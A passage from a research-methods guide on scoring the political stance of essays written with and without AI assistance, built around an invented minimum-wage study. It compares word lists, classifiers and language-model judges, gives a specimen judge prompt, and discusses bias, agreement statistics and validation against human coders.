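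Changing platforms also reduced performance by a similar amount in Skórski and Landowska's study. Across the five foundations and both corpora, F1 fell by between 0.05 and 0.16 when the training data came from the other platform. Reddit comments and tweets are both casual social media writing, so moving to essays might be a bigger change.

A minimum-wage essay would differ in almost every way from the tweets used to train a P-Stance classifier. Those tweets average 30 words, and the classifier processes at most 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It would cut off a 500-word essay somewhere in the introduction, so if the writer sets out the background first and takes a side at the end, the score would not reflect their conclusion. The team could avoid the cut by splitting the essay into chunks, but they would then face the problems of averaging sentence scores.

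The tweets also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They are full of slang, hashtags and sarcasm, and contain little or no text like the even, carefully organised prose that assistants tend to produce. If assisted essays differ more from the training data than unassisted ones do, the classifier may make different errors on the two groups. The safest remedy is to train on minimum-wage essays from both groups, labelled under the study's own codebook.

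### When to use them

Word lists and trained classifiers appeal mainly because they don't change. A team can save and publish a word list or a classifier's weights, and get identical scores from the same essays ten years later. But the maker of a commercial language model can alter it without documenting the change, as Faulborn and colleagues note, or withdraw it.

Trained classifiers also take little computing power to run. Faulborn and colleagues trained theirs in less than an hour on a single graphics card. Labelling the training text by hand takes the most effort, and using unlabelled text as well can reduce it. With only 100 labelled tweets per politician and a large pool of unlabelled ones, a version of BERTweet scored 0.75 on P-Stance, compared with 0.805 when trained on the full labelled set alone.

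Even so, training a classifier may not be worthwhile for a small study. It makes more sense for 400,000 posts than for the minimum-wage team's 4,000 essays. If the team needed 1,320 labelled essays for training and another 264 for testing, people would have to label about 40% of the collection, and the team could use those labels to compare the two groups without a classifier.

Mistakes are easiest to trace with a word list. A researcher can highlight every match, see that "protect" appears after "won't", and count how often this happens in assisted and unassisted text. It is harder to tell why a classifier gave a particular score, but because the classifier is fixed, the researcher can change one word at a time and see how the score changes.

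Neither a word list nor a trained classifier has to come from the company that makes the assistant. A fine-tuned encoder learns what counts as support for a policy from human coders' labels, and an encoder released before ChatGPT was not trained to behave as an assistant. This makes it less likely to share the assistant's leanings, although it may have other political biases from its original training text. An encoder can still pick up a language model's leanings if the model labels its training data, and some teams in *StanceEval 2026* used language models to label extra training data.

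## Scoring with a language model as judge

A judge needs no training data. The team pastes its codebook and an essay into a prompt, and the model returns a label. A team could score all 4,000 minimum-wage essays this way in an afternoon, then revise the codebook and score them again the next day. But the team can just as easily keep revising the prompt until the results look right.

### Setting up the judge

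The prompt should name the target. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) tested several prompts with eight models, including GPT-3.5, on tweets from the 2016 stance competition in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*. The average F1 was 0.44 when the prompt only asked whether a tweet was for, against or neutral. It rose to 0.57 when the prompt also named the target and explained that the text was a social media post.

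The judge's prompt should leave out information about the writer. *Read Between the Lines* (Sucu et al., 2025) reports that adding details about the user improved accuracy on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. But such details can hide an assistant's effect on the text, as in the example of the union organiser. The prompt also shouldn't reveal which group an essay belongs to.

The prompt should not give the judge a role. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a model which of two business descriptions was more likely to succeed. Its answers shifted by 69 percentage points when the prompt told it to answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor.

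The team then chooses between a label and a numerical scale. In the same study, gpt-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when asked whether the first business was better than the second, but leaned towards "yes" when asked for a rating on a five-point scale or a probability. Labels suit the minimum-wage essays because the codebook defines each label, whereas nobody has defined the difference between a score of 60 and a score of 70. If the team also wants to score moral foundations, it should use a separate prompt, because Camuffo and colleagues found that asking for ten ratings together instead of one at a time moved one of GPT-4o's scores by about 15 points out of 100.

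Models don't always answer with one of the permitted labels. Dubreuil and colleagues told their models to answer only "favor" or "against", but a small Llama 3 model gave some other answer for 61% of the P-Stance tweets, compared with 0.04% for GPT-3.5. A team should count invalid answers separately for assisted and unassisted essays, and score those essays again instead of dropping them.

### A specimen prompt

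A prompt for the minimum-wage essays might read:

> Label the position that the essay below expresses on this target: any increase in the legal minimum wage above its current level.
>
> Read the whole essay. Judge only what it expresses, not what the writer may privately believe or how they produced the text. Ignore tone, confidence and quality of writing. Count a quoted opinion only if the writer endorses it.
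>
> FOR: supports an increase, even with conditions.
> AGAINST: opposes any increase, even with regret.
> BOTH SIDES: gives reasons for and against and does not choose.
> NO POSITION: discusses the minimum wage without arguing or hinting at a side.
> UNRELATED: is about something else.
> CANNOT TELL: hints at a side, but not clearly enough to label.
>
> Example: an essay weighs benefits and harms, then recommends a modest, phased increase. Label: FOR.
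> Example: an essay weighs benefits and harms, then says policymakers must consider both. Label: BOTH SIDES.
> Example: an essay describes the strain of two minimum-wage jobs and never mentions the law. Label: CANNOT TELL.
>
> Answer with one label from the list and nothing else.
>
> Essay: [text]

The prompt leaves out the codebook's confidence rating, because the team can run each essay several times and see how often the label changes. The team can then take the most common label or average the scores. If ten runs give seven *for* and three *both sides*, the most common label gives a score of 1 and the average gives 0.7. The average keeps more information, but the team should choose a method before it compares the groups.

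For every answer, the team should log the exact prompt, the label order, the dated model version, the settings, the date and the raw output, because nobody can repeat the measurement without them.

### How often judges match people

In 2023 and 2024, several studies reported that language models labelled text at least as well as crowd workers, and far more cheaply. Many researchers therefore stopped checking the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and that 48 of those disregarded validation. Matching crowd workers is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because a study needs labels that follow its codebook, and a hurried crowd worker may not provide them either.

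Newer models still disagree with careful coders fairly often. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labeled headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict as biased against one side, biased against both, unbiased and so on. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the researchers agreed with one another at 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5 agreed with their final labels at only 0.34 when given no definitions of the labels, and substantially more when given definitions. The models tested tended to react to emotive words and to mistake quoted opinions for the author's own, which is why the specimen prompt has a rule about quotations.

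Results for stance were similar on the Chinese conversations where models struggled with neutral messages. GPT-5.6 labelled about 75% of those messages correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 about 73%.

The two studies by Skorski and Landowska showed that a judge's measured accuracy on moral content depends on how a study decides which labels are correct. Accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Across 37 labelling tasks, Baumann and colleagues found average F1 scores ranging from about 0.2 to above 0.8, so a team scoring Schwartz's values can't rely on a judge's accuracy on stance.

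### Party names

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested whether a party's name changes how models label an otherwise identical statement. They used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, with anything that identified the party removed. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four: the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for...". Two OpenAI models and two Llama models labelled every version ten times as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

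The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with the version that named no party. The last column converts them to a scale from −1 to +1, like the one for the minimum-wage essays.

| Party named | Positive | Negative | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 | +0.25 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 | +0.12 |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | +17.2 | −0.33 |

The People's Party label also made the models' answers more negative, but the effect was smaller and was statistically significant only in analyses that accounted for differences between statements.

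An earlier experiment had put the same statements to ten human coders. They reacted to the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to either centrist party. The contrast is clear for the Social Democrats, whose name had no measurable effect on the human coders. It is weaker for the People's Party, because the human estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with an effect like the models'. Where both reacted, the models reacted more strongly. In matching analyses, naming the Greens made a positive label 22 points more likely from people and 46 points more likely from models. (That analysis estimates the effect for a typical statement, while the table averages over all of them, which is why its figure is smaller.)

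The models' behaviour is somewhat reasonable, since a vague promise of a "modern" immigration policy probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But a codebook that covers only what the text expresses rules this inference out, and an assistant could easily change how often people mention a party.

Suppose 40% of the essays written alone and 10% of the assisted ones mention the writer's loyalty to a centre-left party, because the assistant tends to cut personal details. If a mention raises an essay's score by 0.12, the judge would understate the assisted group's shift towards the rise by 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.04, which is half of the real shift of 0.08.

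### Plain language, tone and political leaning

Dubreuil and colleagues looked at whether a text's reading level affects its label. They sorted debate posts and tweets by Flesch reading ease, a score that falls as sentences and words get longer:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A score of 80 or more counts as easy, and one between 30 and 60 as difficult. For example, "My staff can't pay their rent on this wage. It has to go up." scores 115. An assistant might rewrite it as "The current minimum wage is insufficient to cover my employees' housing costs, which necessitates an increase." This version makes the same case but scores 32.

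The researchers compared how often each model recognised the same human-labelled stance in simple and complex texts. Several models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the post was written simply. The gap reached 40 percentage points for Mistral 7B. Several models also tended to label complex posts as favouring Barack Obama. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the dataset has only about 180 posts against marijuana, and the direction varied by topic and model. All five models were small or are now old. Still, if an assistant makes people's prose more complex, any such effect could look like a change of stance.

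The same study compared tweets in African American English with tweets in standard American English. Its abstract reports that models linked African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, but its results show little bias of this kind. Only FLAN-T5 showed the pattern for Trump, and only weakly.

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that a text's sentiment skewed the models' stance labels, and that the models favoured certain labels for controversial targets such as abortion and Hillary Clinton. The more biased models were generally less accurate.

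A judge may also recognise one side's arguments more reliably than the other's. Ng and colleagues sorted the stances in three datasets into left-leaning and right-leaning, counting support for Clinton as left-leaning, for example, and support for Trump as right-leaning. Accuracy differed significantly between the two sides in every dataset, but the favoured side varied. The paper's text and its table of scores conflict on which side did better in two of the three datasets, so the study is better evidence of a gap than of its direction. The gap did not differ significantly between models or prompts, which suggests that much of it came from the texts or their human labels. This problem is separate from any tendency of a judge to favour its own writing or text that matches its own leanings.

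### Wording, repeated runs and model updates

Rewording the question can change a judge's answer about the same essay, even when the codebook stays the same. Camuffo and colleagues kept their two business descriptions fixed and reworded the question while trying to preserve its meaning. Rearranging its clauses moved the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while swapping in synonyms moved them by only 3, which could have been chance.

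Results also varied between runs of the same prompt. Over 100 runs, the probability GPT-4o assigned to the first description ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Models normally choose words partly at random, but setting a parameter called temperature to 0 makes them choose the likeliest word each time. Camuffo and colleagues report that the variation persisted even at this setting because of small differences in how the hardware does the calculations.

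These figures come from one pair of business descriptions, which may have been close to a tie. Small changes affect close calls most, so the score of an essay that plainly supports a higher minimum wage would probably be harder to shift. Essays that argue both sides are most at risk, and the assisted group has more of them.

Repeated runs average out a judge's random variation but don't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. Suppose a judge labels a borderline essay *for* in 70% of runs and *both sides* in the rest. Even if all 2,000 essays in a group were this borderline and the judge scored each only once, the randomness would give the group's mean a standard error of just 0.01, because errors on different essays offset one another. If the wording pushes every borderline essay the same way, the errors don't offset, and adding essays or runs doesn't reduce the shift in the mean.

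For single labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend three to five wordings, 20 runs of each and models from two different families. Scoring 4,000 essays this way would take at least 480,000 answers. Since repeated runs add little to a comparison of large groups, the team could use the full design on only 200 essays, to measure how much the labels vary, and score the other 3,800 once for each combination of three wordings and two models. This would take about 47,000 answers in total.

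Unannounced model updates can also change scores. Even two named versions from one company can differ greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choice between the two business descriptions only 35% of the time. If a team scored the essays written alone in spring and the assisted ones in autumn, an update in between could by itself create a difference between the two groups' scores. The team can avoid this by scoring both groups together in random order with a fixed, dated version. Camuffo and colleagues also advise keeping a fixed set of texts to score again whenever the version changes.

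### Opposite conclusions from the same essays

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for reaching a wrong conclusion because of how a researcher set up the model, whether on purpose or by accident. This could happen in the invented study. Suppose one prompt adds that an essay counts as *for* if it accepts that a rise would help some workers, and another adds that an essay counts as *against* if it leaves a serious objection unanswered. Both rules sound sensible. Suppose also that they change only the labels of essays that argue both sides, which are 8% of the essays written alone and 24% of the assisted ones.

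| Prompt | Written alone | Assisted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the codebook | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Counts balanced essays as *for* | 0.20 | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Counts balanced essays as *against* | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

All three shifts are statistically significant, so a team could report that the assistant moved people strongly towards a higher minimum wage, or that it moved them away from one, and support either claim with a reasonable-looking prompt.

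Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens with real data. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and labelled the texts with 18 models, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

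Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found one in 94% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference in 70% of cases.

Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions unintentionally. With GPT-4o and an ordinary prompt, the chance of finding a difference where the human labels showed none was 26%, and the chance of missing a real one was 32%. For another 4% of real differences, the model's labels showed a significant difference in the wrong direction. Weighting true and false hypotheses equally gives an overall risk of (26 + 32 + 4)/2, or 31%. Conclusions were least reliable when results were close to the threshold for statistical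 significance, where changing a few labels can change the conclusion. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

The study removes texts on which coders disagreed and treats the remaining human labels as free of error, so these rates may be too high or too low. About half of the groups came from splitting texts by keyword, a less natural comparison than assisted versus unassisted writing.

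### What larger models and better prompts fix

Larger models reduce the risk of wrong conclusions. In the Llama family, the overall rate fell from 50% with 1 billion parameters to 37% with 8 billion and 32% with 70 billion, though the gains shrank as the models grew. GPT-4o was the best model tested, and current models may well do better. But high accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

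Asking a model to reason for longer may not make its answers steadier. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two business plans, more reasoning raised its average score from 55 to 65 and spread the scores out further. The plans had no correct score, so we can't tell whether the longer reasoning improved the judgments, but a team needs to keep the reasoning setting fixed.

Results from Ng and Banik and their colleagues show that naming the target and defining the labels in the prompt improves accuracy. Telling a model to watch for bias seems less useful. Ng and colleagues had models explain a text's political slant before labelling its stance. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this lowered the average F1 on news articles from 0.49 to 0.34 and made little difference on tweets.

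Baumann and colleagues found that detailed prompts and prompts with examples led to slightly fewer wrong conclusions. Detail and examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation their analysis could explain. That figure probably understates how much a good prompt helps, because the analysis held accuracy constant and explained only 15% of the total variation. Still, rewording a prompt can easily change a study's conclusion, and no style of prompt reliably produces the right conclusion.

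A team can at least keep its hopes from influencing its choice of prompt and model. It can choose the prompts using a few dozen essays without knowing which are assisted, write down its choices before comparing the groups, and report the shift under every prompt and model it tried. If it also has human labels, it can pick the model that matches them best. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, picking the model this way lowered the rate of wrong conclusions by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

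## Checking the scores against human coders

The judge in the invented study is 90% accurate, but its errors create a false shift. The team can't detect this from the judge's output, so they need people to label some of the essays.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The minimum-wage team should draw essays at random from each group separately, for instance 300 of the 2,000 written alone and 300 of the 2,000 written with assistance. Every essay then has a 15% chance of selection. If the team checked only essays that looked doubtful, it would learn little about the judge's errors on the rest.

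The sample has to be large enough to compare the judge's errors between groups, which takes more essays than estimating its overall accuracy. The judge's mean error is 0.12 higher for assisted essays. With 50 essays from each group, the 95% confidence interval around that difference would run from about 0 to 0.24, so the team could barely tell whether the errors differed between groups. With 300 from each group, it would run from about 0.07 to 0.17, and the team would know that the judge had created part of the shift. The interval would still be wide compared with the real shift of 0.08.

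Two coders should label every essay independently, with a third settling disagreements. Joseph and colleagues did this with 1,372 tweets, which they sampled to cover people with different survey answers and levels of Twitter activity. Four of the five coders didn't know how the sample was drawn. The fifth drew it but didn't know how many people were in each category.

The coders scoring the minimum-wage essays shouldn't know which ones were written with an AI assistant, because a coder who expects assistants to sound left-wing may score those essays as more left-wing than they are. The team should mix the two groups in random order and delete leftover assistant text such as "Here is your revised essay". Coders may still recognize assisted essays by their style, so after the scoring is finished, the team can ask them to guess which essays were assisted, then report how often they were right.

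The team should also recruit coders from the political left and right, and have one from each side label every essay. Each coder should get the same mix of assisted and unassisted essays. Otherwise, a coder who labels too many essays as supportive might get mostly assisted ones, and that bias would look like the assistant's influence.

Finally, coders shouldn't see the judge's labels. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of how papers report AI evaluations, a human coder worked without seeing the model's answers or the quotations supporting them. So the 88% agreement between the coder and the model can't come from the coder following the model's suggestions.

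### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if they both use one label often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose they agree on 80% of essays, and each labels 40% *for*, 30% *neutral* and 30% *against*. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.70. The coders achieved about 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

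Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, allows for missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If all disagreements count equally, alpha in this example is also about 0.70. But the team may want confusing *for* with *against* to count more than confusing *for* with *neutral*. With scores of +1, 0 and −1, it can weight each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores, which is 4 for opposite sides and 1 for neighbouring labels. Expected disagreement is then 1.38. If all the disagreements involve *neutral*, alpha is 1 − 0.20/1.38, or 0.86. If they are all between *for* and *against*, alpha is 0.42, while kappa is 0.70 in both cases.

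*Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a study of contradictions between political statements, used an ordered version of alpha for its five-label scheme and an unordered version for its three-label scheme. The minimum-wage team could also use both, because confusing *argues both sides* with *takes no position* doesn't change an essay's score but does change the table that reports the zero-scoring labels separately.

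Rare labels can make kappa and alpha low even when coders agree on most texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on people recoding texts from published political science studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, coders agreed on over 85% of texts but alpha was below 0.45. When labels are this rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one label could shift alpha a lot. In the invented study, about three of the 300 assisted essays would be *unrelated*, far too few to judge agreement on that label. The team should therefore report raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa or alpha.

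### Which errors, and in which direction

Suppose the 600 essays have the same mix of views and errors as the full collection. The team merges the four zero-scoring labels into *neutral*, then compares the judge's labels with the final human labels and counts each kind of mistake.

| Human label → judge's label | Change in score | Written alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| For → neutral | −1 | 9 | 0 |
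| Neutral → against | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Neutral → for | +1 | 6 | 21 |
| Against → neutral | +1 | 6 | 9 |
| Total mistakes | | 30 | 30 |
| Mean error per essay | | −0.02 | +0.10 |

Kappa between the judge and the human labels is 0.85 for the whole sample, 0.85 for the unassisted essays and 0.84 for the assisted ones. Even calculating kappa separately for each group would not reveal the problem, because kappa, like accuracy, ignores the direction of mistakes. The team needs this table, with separate columns for assisted and unassisted essays.

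The check against human coders should also test whether the judge makes more mistakes on neutral assisted essays simply because there are more of them. Human coders marked 102 of the unassisted essays as neutral, and the judge labelled 6 of these (6%) *for*. They marked 120 of the assisted essays as neutral, and the judge labelled 21 of these (18%) *for*. The error rate is higher for the assisted essays, so their larger number does not fully explain the extra mistakes. Dubreuil and colleagues made the same comparison, known as equal opportunity, between simple and complex texts.

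Splitting *neutral* back into the codebook's labels might show that most of the 21 essays argue both sides. The team could then add a clearer example to the prompt, but it would need to test the new prompt on freshly labelled essays.

The direction of errors can also depend on how plainly people state their views. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated texts on seven features, such as whether they named the target and whether they were sarcastic, and combined the ratings into an index of indirectness from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o-mini misclassified more direct tweets, it tended to answer *against*. On the most indirect tweets (index above 0.8), it answered *none* 75% of the time and was right only 37.5% of the time. GPT-4o had a weaker tendency towards *against* on direct tweets but answered *none* even more often on indirect ones. Both models are old. GPT-4o-mini also produced the main index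 ratings, though two other models gave similar ratings on a sample of 200 texts.

An assistant that helps people state their views plainly could therefore change the mix of errors in a group. The judge's average error would then differ between the groups even if it scored equally direct essays the same way.

### When people disagree

Trained coders can disagree a lot about political content. In *Political Ideology and Polarization of Policy Positions* (2021), agreement between coders before any discussion, measured by alpha, was 0.68 for foreign policy, 0.44 for economic issues and 0.39 for social issues.

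In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) separates disagreement that better design can reduce, such as that caused by confusion over overlapping categories, from disagreement that reflects coders' identities and real differences in how they evaluate things. For the second kind, a majority vote favours whichever group has the most coders. Her data are ratings of political images, which are more a matter of opinion than judgments of whether an essay supports a higher minimum wage. Judgments of whether an essay appeals to fairness or loyalty may fall in between.

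Coders' politics affect some labels and not others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about Covid vaccination. Party significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the commenter was vaccinated or regretted it. Kappa for the subject label was almost the same for every pairing of parties (0.50 to 0.51), so comparing kappas would not have revealed the difference. *DpgMedia2019* (2019) found no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning coders of Dutch news, though more than half of their labels were "non-partisan".

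The minimum-wage team can compare the average scores from left-leaning and right-leaning coders within each group of essays. If left-leaning coders give higher scores than right-leaning coders only to assisted essays, the size of the shift depends on who does the coding, and the team should report it separately for each set of coders.

Some texts don't contain enough information to settle a disagreement between coders. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) collected eight labels per sentence, and some sentences received all three possible labels. The stance of those sentences seemed to depend on who was speaking or what the speaker was responding to. The team should keep both coders' original labels for disputed essays, because a single final label makes the answer look more certain than it is.

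Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can be expected to do. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two graduate students relabel texts from four education datasets, using the same instructions as the models. They used the students' errors to estimate how much of each model's error came from the task, and found that this part barely changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. However, their formula makes this likely. If people make a given kind of error at a rate *h* and the model at a rate *m*, the part attributed to the task is *hm*/(*h* + *m*). With *h* at 0.20, reducing *m* from 0.40 to 0.30 lowers that part only from 0.133 to 0.120. The students' error rates are still a useful benchmark for the models, even without dividing the models' error into parts.

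The human labels may not be more accurate than the judge's. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* analysed 14,164 human annotations of television advertisements and compared estimates based on human labels and on a model's labels with one that allowed for noise in the human ratings. The model-based estimates were sometimes closer to it, particularly for features on which people disagreed most. If the minimum-wage coders often disagree, some of what the team calls the judge's error will be the coders' error.

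### Labels influenced by AI

Researchers may have coders review a model's labels instead of starting from scratch, to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of this in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and local support during the pandemic. They chose from a codebook of 20 themes, and a theme counted as present if at least three of the five chose it.

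A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats: a list below the excerpt, the same list marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form.

| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
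| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows use the plain list of suggestions. GPT-4 appeared far more accurate even though its labels hadn't changed. "Basing decisions on data" also went from the rarest personal motivation for getting vaccinated to tied for second most common, which could have changed a study's conclusions. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

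The suggestions made people more confident. They didn't make people faster, though those who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. Some suggestions may have been right, since the unassisted crowd workers often disagreed, and expert coders might resist suggestions better. But labels that a model has influenced can't provide an independent check on that model.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found less reason for concern about showing coders the model's labels. Two people checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. Agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing the labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. A test with two people and 40 texts is too small to show that the labels had no influence.

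In the invented study, if coders accepted half of the judge's mistakes in each group, the measured difference in mean error would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, and the judge would look much less biased than it is.

Coders who secretly paste essays into a chatbot could cause the same problem. The team can forbid this but can't easily see what remote coders do. It could ask supervised coders to label a few dozen of the same essays in person. If the remote coders agree with the judge much more often than the supervised coders do, the remote coders may be using AI.

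### Whether the scores measure the right thing

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures the right construct. A word list, for example, is reliable because it always gives the same text the same score, but it may be useless for measuring stance. The team can test the coders' reliability over time by having them relabel 30 essays a few weeks later without seeing their earlier labels.

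Agreement between coders doesn't establish validity either. *Whose truth is it anyway* rejects the assumption that consensus among coders guarantees a correct interpretation. The coders may all be following a codebook that misses what the team wants to measure.

To test validity, the team can ask all writers how strongly they support a higher minimum wage before they start writing, then compare their answers with the scores. Among the essays written alone, those by supporters should score higher on average than those by opponents.

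Scores from text won't match survey answers perfectly, since people don't always express the views they hold. Joseph and colleagues found that, excluding people with neutral survey answers, about 30% of those whose tweets seemed to favour vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in the survey. The time between tweet and survey explains only part of this gap, because people's answers in different waves of the survey matched each other more often than their tweets matched their answers.

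The team should run this test mainly on essays written without the assistant. If an assisted essay's score doesn't match its writer's stated position, the score may be wrong, or the assistant may have changed what the writer expressed, which is the effect the team wants to measure.

Another test compares scores for groups whose views are already known. A validation checklist from GESIS, a German social science institute, includes comparing scores with "surrogate labels", which stand in for direct human coding. For the minimum wage, the team could collect essays from union campaigners who want a rise and from members of a business group that opposes one. If the two groups' average scores are similar, the instrument is probably not measuring stance.

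Even if the scores separate the two groups, they may reflect who wrote the essays rather than what the essays argue. To check, the team should remove the organisations' names and phrases such as "our members", then score the essays again. Campaigners also tend to write one-sided essays, which are easier to score. The team can test harder cases by asking volunteers to write essays that weigh both sides without choosing one, and checking that these score close to 0.

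## Telling a change of style from a change of stance

An instrument can distinguish union campaigners' writing from business owners' and still incorrectly score text written with an AI assistant's help. Assistants tend to make prose more formal, more confident and less personal, whatever position it takes. An instrument may then score the confidence as a stronger opinion, the formal vocabulary as moral concern, or the missing "I" as neutrality.

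| Invented sentence | What changed | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| "I reckon the wage has to go up, my staff can't live on it." | Nothing (original) | For |
| "The minimum wage must rise, as current pay does not cover basic living costs." | Style | For |
| "The minimum wage must not rise, as current margins do not cover higher labour costs." | Style and stance | Against |

A good stance instrument gives the first two sentences the same score and the third the opposite score. Style sensitivity is the change in an instrument's score when the wording changes but the position does not. Here, it is the second sentence's score minus the first's. If style sensitivity isn't zero on average, it produces a differential error, because the assisted essays have been reworded this way more than the others.

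The effects of AI editing vary. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had open-weight models improve student essays and other argumentative texts. The models used longer words, merged sentences and shortened all but the briefest texts. But English texts became more negative in tone on average, while German ones became more positive. A team therefore has to check how its own assistant changes prose.

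### Same author, different prediction

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati and colleagues studied how rewriting by LLMs affects the clues a text gives about its author. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite human texts using ordinary requests, such as to rephrase a text or fix its grammar. Of the rewritten texts, 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The texts also became more alike, with the variance in writing complexity falling by 21–50%.

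The researchers also trained classifiers on the original texts to predict things they already knew about the writers: the party and age of members of Congress, from official records, and the moral concerns of Facebook users, from a questionnaire. They then ran the classifiers on the rewritten texts.

| Trait | F1, original | F1, rewritten | F1, guessing | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
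| Moral concerns | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | Stronger concerns (*d* = 0.61) |
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | Older (*d* = 1.09) |
| Party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 | Republicans labelled Democrats (*d* = 1.35) |

Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the party result uses 868 data points from a sample of only 710 speakers, so the comparison is probably between repeated runs of the classifiers rather than between people. A *d* of 1.09 doesn't mean that authors seemed a full standard deviation older.

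The writers' ages and parties had not changed, so the classifiers were responding to something in the rewriting, but it's less clear that they were responding only to style. Besides the similarity scores, the evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning comes from four of the researchers, who compared 20 pairs of Reddit stories and rated their similarity at 2.97 out of 3 on average. If a model had softened a Republican's attack on welfare spending, a classifier that moved the speech towards the Democrats would have been partly right, and ratings of Reddit stories wouldn't reveal the change in stance.

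The classifiers also differed from a stance instrument because they predicted who wrote a text, not what it argued. They did this poorly even on the originals. All three rewriting models are now more than two years old. The study gives good reason to suspect that a classifier is sensitive to style, but a team can't apply the study's numbers to its own classifier.

Rewriting affected some word lists more than others. The correlation between people's concern for purity and their use of religious words barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.211. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060 and was no longer statistically significant, though a drop that small could easily be chance.

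### What readers infer from polished text

People respond to style too. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers rated each text and its writer on 29 attributes, including extremity and confidence. The AI-assisted versions differed significantly from the writers' own paragraphs on all of them.

| Perceived attribute | Change with AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
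| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the GPT-4o model then used in ChatGPT had effects of almost the same average size, and no two of them produced significant effects in opposite directions.

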